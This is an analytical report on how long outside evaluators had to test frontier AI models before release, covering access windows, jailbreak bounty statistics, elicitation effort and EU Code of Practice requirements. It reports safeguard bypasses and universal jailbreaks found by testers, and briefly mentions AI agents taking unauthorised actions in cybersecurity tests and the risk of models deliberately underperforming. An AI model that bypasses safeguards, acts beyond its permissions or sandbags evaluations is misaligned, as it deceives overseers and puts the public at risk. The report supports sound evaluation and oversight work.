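*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen, lists testing durations that developers and evaluators had published for earlier releases. Chen did the research with Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it, and asks readers who need verified information to go to the original documents. The developers of all the models below have since released more capable ones.

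| Release | Tester | Time, as Chen reports it | Document Chen cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Technical report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, continuing afterwards | System card |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | METR's report |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
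| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | System card |
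| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | System card |

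The table is only weak evidence that testing windows have shrunk since 2024. The GPT-4o entry covers a whole red-teaming campaign, and Chen inferred the part before launch from its start date, whereas the later entries mostly describe one organisation's work. Chen also left out every release with no published duration, and warns that the remaining ones may not be typical. The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison is a single pair of successive Opus models, for which UK AISI's time fell from 8 days to 3 working days.

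For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gives the testing time as 15 days, and METR gives it as three weeks. The two figures match if OpenAI meant working days, but differ by about six days if it meant calendar days.

### Three ways to count the same test

The amount of time UK AISI had to test Claude Opus 4.5 depends on how it is counted. According to Chen, testing began on 13 November 2025 and lasted 8 days, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November, 11 days after testing began.

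UK AISI's testing reportedly lasted 8 days, although the first of these dates is 11 days before launch. If testing began on Thursday the 13th, it ended the following Thursday and included one weekend, which leaves six business days. None of these three figures gives the working time, which depends on how many people took part and what else they had to do that week.

The choice between business days and calendar days matters when a reader compares the test with a recommended minimum. Guidance on outside testing tends to use business days, and 20 is a common figure. UK AISI had 6 business days, which is 30% of that. Comparing its 11 calendar days with 20 business days would wrongly give 55%.

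The same calculation is possible for a few other entries on Chen's list.

| Test | From first access or testing to launch | Period of testing | Weekdays in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, METR | 9 days | 3–9 September 2024 | 5 |
| GPT-5, METR | 28 days | 10 July to 1 August 2025 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week from 22 September 2025 | At most 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 11 days | 13–20 November 2025 | 6 |

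For GPT-5, the period runs from METR's first checkpoint to its preliminary results. Chen says this appears to be the longest documented access window among the recent models listed, but could not establish whether METR kept its access until release. If it did, METR had the model for exactly 20 business days before launch day, which only just reaches the recommended figure.

US CAISI had access to Opus 4.5 for a week, and the documented red teaming took at least two to three days of that. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. That period has six weekdays, so SecureBio spent three days on each checkpoint if it divided its time evenly and took the weekend off.

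### When a tester declines to give a verdict

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another on Monday, 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic doesn't state in the system card how long Apollo had access. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release.

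Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. This was probably more useful to readers than a brief report of no serious problems, which they might have mistaken for clearance. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing the decision, since it could have left Apollo out of the system card.

A longer window alone might not have been enough, because Apollo, like METR with Mythos 5, lacked tests that suited the new model. A developer could help by giving evaluators earlier notice, or an early checkpoint to practise on, even if the window for the final version stayed short. Short notice has been a problem before. Chen reports that Anthropic itself described the arrangements for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as made at "fairly short notice".

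### Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI

Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release evaluations of its models. Similar American organisations did get access.

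Anthropic does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving out the institute. It did not reply to ITPro before publication. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report, says the company declined to comment. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed this.

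UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, partly explained the institute's exclusion in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The exclusion therefore did not single out UK AISI, but de Zoete did not say who set the rule or why.

Stronger evidence of American involvement emerged later that month, though it concerned other models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report about Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the account when ITPro published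 it. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so if the policy existed then, it did not always prevent the institute from testing a model before release.

Under a rule that the US goes first, the British institute might eventually get every model but would have less of the short period before launch to test it, unless the developer delayed the launch.

According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), UK AISI lost the access it had in earlier collaborations, when it received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. Anthropic had changed its defences in response to the institute's findings. Testers can still find faults after a launch, but by then the public is already using the model with those safeguards.

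Ticong also notes that, weeks before the launch, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the provider's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cybersecurity evaluations. Ticong doesn't report that this led to the decision on Mythos 5.1, or explain why Anthropic treated that model differently from Mythos 5.

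Anthropic's June system card has four sections on work by UK AISI, covering hacking, safeguards, alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. The September card's table of contents lists no sections on UK AISI's work, a change readers could easily miss.

### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have begun to set out their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at its launch event. Speakers at the event came from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and other groups that test AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations".

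AEF-1, as quoted by Chen, says that evaluating "substantially novel systems" in many cases takes 20 business days or more, counting all stages of the evaluation. The EU Code of Practice uses the same number.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. Before a release, it tests snapshots as close as possible to the public version, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it had and for how long. If it believes its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report.

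Other conditions concern who controls the findings. SecureBio chooses its own methods, discloses its funding, and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

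The conditions on independence matter because a long test by an outside team isn't necessarily independent. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but Chen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

If every evaluator published how long it had access, readers wouldn't have to rely on the developer for that information, and could have compared how long METR had with Mythos 5 and with Mythos 5.1. But evaluators can't force a developer to grant 20 days, and an evaluator that insists on it may get no access at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights in an agreement before the review. This makes a developer less likely to restrict access during the review or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result, but it can't fully prevent either, because evaluators may not know in advance what kinds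 of access they will need.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses AEF-1 to analyse twelve evaluation projects and treats "not documented" as unreported rather than absent. The same reading applies to a system card that gives no duration for outside testing.

### When a short window is enough

The industry's estimates of testing time are much shorter than 20 business days. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can complete a benchmark comparison with an older model within days, and that a closer look at whether a model removes a particular obstacle to causing harm takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Testers need longer if early findings require more investigation or more experts. The forum gives no timeline for simulated attacks with human participants, but suggests that developers might run them periodically instead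 of for each release.

These estimates are hard to apply to outside testers. The forum's report excludes third-party assessments, and a developer's own team starts with working software, computing power and colleagues who know the model. An outside team may spend its first days getting its tools to run. The estimates are also more than a year and a half old. Models can now work on a single task for many hours, so each trial can take longer.

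The two sides may also have different jobs in mind. In a later report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says these can confirm a developer's claims, add methodological independence and supplement the developer's expertise. A team might need only a week to confirm a developer's results by repeating a few of its tests, but it would need far longer to design and carry out its own investigation of a new kind of model.

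There is a good argument for short tests of small updates. If outsiders have already cleared one model after thorough testing, and benchmarks show that the next model is no more capable, they need only check the comparison. Anthropic reasoned this way about the AI research abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, since Mythos Preview was more capable than either. It could not do so for Mythos 5, which was more capable than all its predecessors. By that reasoning, outside testers should have had a long window for Mythos 5, yet UK AISI described its time with Fable 5's safeguards as "compressed".

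Mythos 5.1 looks like a better candidate for a brief assessment, but its small average gain in capability hid a larger one in an area that matters for safety. Even a brief assessment should therefore include a few demanding tests in the most dangerous areas. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, against 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, with heavily overlapping intervals. But METR found it markedly better than Opus 5 and Fable 5 at a constrained version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend increase in specific abilities relevant to AI research, although it thought that training on similar tasks might explain the result.

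Safeguards should be considered separately, because a developer can change them while the model stays almost the same. In June, Trajectory Labs had an attack that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Three working days would not have been enough. Developers who want to justify a short testing window could name the last version outsiders tested at length and list what has changed since then in both the model and its safeguards.

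## What can a reader infer from hours, trials and null results?

Developers often cite testing hours to support a null result, where testers looked for something and did not find it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, it wrote that an outside bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all harmful requests in an area such as hacking, while a task-specific one unlocks a single task. Those hours were spent attacking a different model, though most readers would assume the model was Fable 5.

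### Who worked the thousand hours

Gray Swan and Anthropic ran the bounty in two parts. In the public part, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic estimates that their roughly 100,000 attempts by June 5 took "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort", or 36 seconds per attempt. That phrase could mean 500 hours or 2,000, but the figure in the launch announcement is "over 1,000 hours". The announcement also doesn't mention which model participants attacked.

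In the private part, vetted participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none contained a successful jailbreak of any kind. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours they spent. At 36 seconds each, the submissions would add up to 20 hours, but participants may have spent much longer on each one.

In both parts, participants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models, as long as the model under attack did the key intellectual work. But they had no API access (a direct connection for software), so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not go back a step after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its reasons for caution.

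The second restriction may matter a lot. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind or restart after a block, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. The company doesn't consider this a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The same attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57% with their standard safeguards, so Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger.

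Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a larger figure of "thousands of hours in total" for attacks on the safeguards by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. This doesn't contradict the first figure, because it covers more testers. But Anthropic didn't break the total down by tester or by model, and the times listed for outside firms in the system card add up to a few weeks of work at most, unless the teams were large.

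### What a thousand hours can rule out

Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each find is independent of the others. The probability that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

For 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.003 jailbreaks per hour, or one every 333 hours. If the true rate were any higher, attackers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. They could still expect to find up to about 30 jailbreaks in 10,000 hours of similar attack. Anthropic described Fable 5 that June as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and 10,000 of them trying for an hour each would reach that total.

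Thirty is the upper limit consistent with the evidence, and the true number could be zero. The limit also depends on the estimated hours. As a rate, it would be one jailbreak every 167 hours if participants worked only 500 hours, and one every 667 if they worked 2,000.

The public contest produced two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. A similar calculation for two successes gives an upper limit of about six per 1,000 hours.

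The same reasoning applies to trials. The chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. The table gives this limit for four null results.

| Result | Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario that a model failed on OpenAI's simulated networks | 16 | 17% |
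| Public jailbreak techniques that an unnamed partner tried on Fable 5 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Private bounty on Fable 5 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Public bounty on Opus 4.8, universal jailbreaks only | 100,000 | 0.003% |

Small numbers of trials can make a model look less capable than it is. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI marks a model as failing a simulated network attack if it never succeeds in 16 trials. GPT-5.4 failed a scenario about getting past a firewall that both the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex and the later GPT-5.5 passed. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at the task, or it may have failed by chance. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all 16 trials in almost one case out of five, even though that success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

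Testers need about 300 trials without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

### Where the assumptions fail

These limits assume that each hour of attack is about equally likely to produce a jailbreak, but attackers differ greatly in skill. Suppose that experts supplied only 10 of the 1,000 hours. The limit on the experts' rate would then be 3/10 per hour, or one jailbreak every 3.3 hours, and the other 990 hours would provide almost no evidence about what an expert could do.

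Two tests of Fable 5 illustrate the problem. The unnamed partner in the table sent the model harmful single-message requests about hacking, and it complied with none of them, with or without any of the 30 public jailbreaks. UK AISI tested the same launch version of the safeguards and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak that worked on single-message requests. Both results can be correct, because the partner tried public jailbreaks while UK AISI's experts developed their own.

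Attackers also learn as they work, so their success rate isn't constant. A thousand people who each try for an hour won't get as far as one team that works on an attack for a week. Anthropic expects its safeguards to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and a public contest is a poor test of that. Trajectory Labs' work is a closer test, because its team spent roughly five days on one published technique. The team didn't find a universal jailbreak, although it got some single responses and made limited progress on longer tasks.

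Repeated ideas weaken the evidence too. At 36 seconds each, many of the 100,000 attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones. If they contained only 500 distinct ideas, the limit would be 0.6% per idea, so three of the next 500 new ideas might work.

Changes to the safeguards also affect how much earlier null results show. Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests), which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new safeguards are stricter, so the earlier null results probably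 still hold. However, Anthropic plans to adjust the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, and the earlier results would be weaker evidence about a looser version.

The Amazon case also shows that a null result depends on what counts as a success. Anthropic could still write on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because it classed the bypass as minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. Anthropic has pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anyone who reports a null result therefore needs to define what counts as a success, preferably before testing starts.

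### Six hours with GPT-5.5

UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work, before the model's release in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final setup worked.

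OpenAI's own account is more reassuring. Other outside red-teamers also attacked the safeguards, including on longer tasks, and OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak they found. OpenAI also monitors accounts for signs of misuse and reserves the riskiest abilities for vetted users, so a successful jailbreak would not necessarily lead to a successful attack. But readers would have learned more from knowing whether anyone reran UK AISI's jailbreak against the final configuration than from another hundred hours of fresh testing, and OpenAI doesn't state this in its description of the institute's test.

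In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. Hashim accepted that they might be, but objected that no outsider had been able to check.

One success after six hours gives a very imprecise rate. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, the average wait could plausibly be anywhere from under two hours to almost 240. The success does prove that the version tested had a universal jailbreak, whereas testers can't rule one out however long they search without success.

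UK AISI's times are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, although the think tank CNAS (2026) mentions the results side by side. UK AISI warned that its time and effort did not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards were relative to others. In about two further days with the model, the institute extended its single-message jailbreak to some steps of longer hacking tasks, but could not reliably get the model to complete the tasks. This looks better for Anthropic, but the institute had spent part of its short testing window adapting its methods to longer tasks.

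Time to the first success could be a good measure if the same team used the same methods and access each time. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months for some models, although every system tested eventually failed. A reader can infer from such figures how much the safeguards slow an attacker down, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are trying to do.

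### Errors that more trials would not fix

The calculations so far account only for chance, not for faults in the test. Finding such faults takes time that developers seldom report.

In June 2026, one such fault led Anthropic to repeat its test of speeding up model training. Training time depends on the processor, but earlier runs had used whichever of several processor types was available. The re-run used a single type. The table shows the results for five of the eight models with published scores.

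| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up in re-run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +45.7% |

The entry for Sonnet 4.6 contains a second correction. The model's system card gave 16.53×, which Anthropic now calls an error, so the table uses the value from the original analysis. The wrong figure matches the published score for Opus 4.5, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row. The re-run score is more than double the one printed in the card.

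Opus 4.6 also fell behind Sonnet 4.6 in the re-run, after originally scoring well above it. Comparing Mythos 5's new score of 69.61× with Mythos Preview's old score would have shown a 64% improvement, but on the corrected test the improvement was 14%. This matters because Anthropic was trying to judge whether AI progress was accelerating.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the old and new scores together. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. More trials on the old setup would not have revealed the fault, because they would have used the same mix of processors, so someone had to examine the setup. Anthropic doesn't state how long this took or how its staff noticed the problem, so a reader can't tell whether it has examined its other tests as closely.

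### How elicitation effort changes scores

A test that works as intended can also understate what a model can do if it allows only one attempt per task. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% with five. The older GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% with five attempts, so it would look like the better model to a reader who compared that score with GPT-5.5's single-attempt score. The margins of error are wide, at 13 to 20 percentage points either way, but extra attempts give a model more chances to succeed whatever the exact scores are.

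The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on these tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks. Performance was still rising at those limits, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what GPT-5.5 could do with a larger token budget, which a determined attacker might well have.

A model sometimes scores low because it stops too soon. In the corrected training-speed test, Opus 4.8 averaged 32.64×, compared with 50.67× for Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and treated the result as good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so most of the gap seems to come from stopping early rather than from lower ability, and better prompting might have closed much of it.

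More elaborate elicitation can also narrow a gap between models. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on two tests of abilities relevant to evading safeguards. Anthropic then optimised the prompts automatically or fine-tuned Mythos 5 on successful attempts, and it performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview had without this extra help. The company concluded that Mythos 5 was not better at stealth than earlier models. That is plausible, but the fairest comparison would give both models the same help.

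Extra effort doesn't always change much. Prompting Mythos 5 to keep going on ExploitBench raised its score by only 3%, so readers can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard amount to every score. They need to see how the score changes with effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) begins to show this by plotting performance against the amount of reasoning a model does. If the curve has levelled off, more reasoning would probably add little, though better tools or more attempts might still raise the score. If it is still climbing at the right-hand edge, the testers stopped before finding the limit.

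### Can automation make up for a short testing period?

A developer could argue that hours and days are an outdated measure of testing effort. Software can run thousands of trials at once, so the whole set takes only as long as the slowest trial. Testers can also reuse tasks and tools they built for earlier models, and they can have good reasons to stop early. UK AISI, for example, has released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough.

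This argument is strong when applied to standard benchmarks, where readers can infer little about the amount of testing from access windows. It is also partly right for safeguards. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to a thousand Nvidia A100 chips running for about a month. The best attack found succeeded on 10% of tasks in a hacking benchmark at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four outside firms also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI notes that returning testers don't have to start from scratch with each model.

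Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The institute had advantages that real attackers lack, such as live feedback from the safeguards and the exact wording of the policy they enforced. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The automated search was very large and evidently useful, but well-informed human testers could still break the safeguards, often within hours.

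A null result from an automated search is more convincing when the same search succeeds against other models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using combinations of more than 60 public techniques. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Because the search worked against the first two models, its failure against the last two is some evidence of stronger defenses. But UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 suggests that the result applies mainly to known techniques, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor.

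FAR.AI also puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for those two models above $14,200. If that is what the unsuccessful search cost, the 95% lower limit on the average cost is only a third of it, or about $4,700, by the same calculation as for hours. This is still about 80 times the $58 that FAR.AI reports for Grok 4.5.

Some work takes time however many computers a tester has. METR could not find Mythos 5's upper limit without building harder tasks. A single trial can take several days, because GPT-5.5 sustained research into software flaws for that long. Testers also have to read the results and repeat the relevant attacks each time a developer changes the safeguards.

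A developer that relies on automation could support the argument by reporting the number of distinct strategies and the results of running the same search on an older version with known weaknesses. Both would be more useful than the number of attempts. Readers would also want to know how much testing took place after the last change to the safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI could report how many of UK AISI's jailbreaks its automated search had already found. If it had found most of them, the search could reasonably replace some of the experts' time, but if it had found almost none, another 700,000 GPU-hours of the same search would probably not help much.

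## What does the EU Code of Practice require on testing effort?

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to tell a regulator many things that their system cards leave out, including how much time and computing power their testers had. It requires them to tell the public much less. The Code also leaves much to developers' judgement. Its only figure for testing time, 20 business days, is an example of what is usually appropriate, so developers can depart from it.

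### Legal standing

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

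Companies that don't sign the Code must show compliance with the AI Act by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code still informs how the Commission judges those alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

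That chapter contains the rules on testing and covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

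The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter probably makes little difference to many of the other signatories, because few companies build models as advanced as those it covers. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta had not signed any part of the Code by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

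The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

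Any fine would be for breaching the Act, so a developer that gave its testers 15 days instead of 20 would presumably not be fined for that alone. The AI Office would have to show that the testing fell short of the Act's own requirements.

### Elicitation and rigour

The chapter's detailed testing standards are in its Appendix 3. They apply to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before putting a model on the EU market and again when its risks change materially.

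Evaluations must be rigorous, meaning that the results are accurate, carry over to the real world, and can be reproduced. The chapter's examples of how to show accuracy include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, inspecting transcripts in detail, and either blinding the people who grade answers or reporting how closely they agree. Anthropic's account of its crop-protection exercise leaves out some of these details, but a developer may demonstrate rigour in other ways.

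Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, to keep the model from scoring below its real ability because testers handled it poorly or because it deliberately underperformed. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the tools and software that customers are likely to use with it.

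Matching likely attackers is a demanding standard if a developer takes it seriously. If a model's scores were still rising when it reached the token limit, as GPT-5.5's were in UK AISI's tests, the developer would need grounds for thinking that the relevant attackers could not use more tokens.

The chapter doesn't specify how capable those attackers are. It describes capability only for people trying to steal a model, where one category is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. If a developer used this profile for its hacking tests, 20 business days might be too short, although testers who start with a helpful-only model don't need to defeat its safeguards.

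Similarly, under Appendix 3.3, the more a developer relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. For example, if a model would be dangerous without its filters, the developer would struggle to justify attacking them for only a few hours.

### Twenty business days

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A PhD, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test would each indicate suitable expertise. Teams must also get adequate access to the model, as well as information such as relevant training data and earlier results. Access may extend to the model's internal workings and its least restricted version.

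The appendix also requires that teams have enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations, given the risk, the method and how new the method is. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

This period covers more than the access window, because a team can design a test before it receives the model and analyse the results after its access ends. METR's 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1 were half the example figure, but METR may have spent more days on preparation and analysis, which would also count. The chapter doesn't state how many of the 20 days a team should have with the model, or how close to the final version the model should be. A developer could give a team four weeks with an early checkpoint and two days with the model it releases, and still claim a period of more than 20 business days.

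Since 20 days could mean very different amounts of work, the appendix separately requires adequate staffing, though it gives no example of how many people that means. It also requires enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower a model's scores. Such support could catch faults like the one in Anthropic's training-speed test.

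Several evaluations can run at the same time, so a developer with enough staff could cover all four named risks in the same four weeks.

### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, and to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources by the same standards that apply to internal teams. The 20-day example therefore applies to outsiders too.

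An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer and can reach its own conclusions. It is less clear how this definition applies to a part-owner such as Microsoft, whose red team tested GPT-5. Microsoft doesn't obviously depend on OpenAI, but it has a financial interest in the result.

Signatories may do without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. This is separate from the 20 days for testing, so doing both in sequence would take eight weeks. If the search fails, signatories must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

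Outside testing is also supposed to continue after release. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The chapter sets no minimum duration for this access. Continuing access could still partly make up for a short testing window before launch, because evaluators can use it to build the tests they lacked the first time.

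### What developers must tell the AI Office

Signatories describe all this in the Model Report they give to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 calls for all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and an account of how the developer conducted and scored the tests, which tasks it used, and how it elicited the model's abilities. The report must also describe the access and other resources that internal and external teams received. Since Appendix 3.5 lists time among those resources, the most natural reading is that the AI Office should learn how long each team had. External evaluators can send their part directly to the AI Office.

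If signatories follow this measure, the AI Office should have much of the information that readers of Anthropic's June card lack, such as how long internal teams spent on the biology tests. But the chapter prescribes no units or format, so one developer could report person-hours by test and another could write that its teams had adequate time. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations are already hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

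The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but too few to check it for faults. Suppose a software bug spoiled 10% of a test's transcripts. The chance that five random samples include at least one spoiled transcript is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Five samples would have a 95% chance of catching the bug only if it affected about 45% of transcripts. For a bug that affects 10% of them, the AI Office would need 29 samples to have the same chance. It can ask for more samples, and whether or not it does, developers must include transcripts that materially affect their understanding of a risk.

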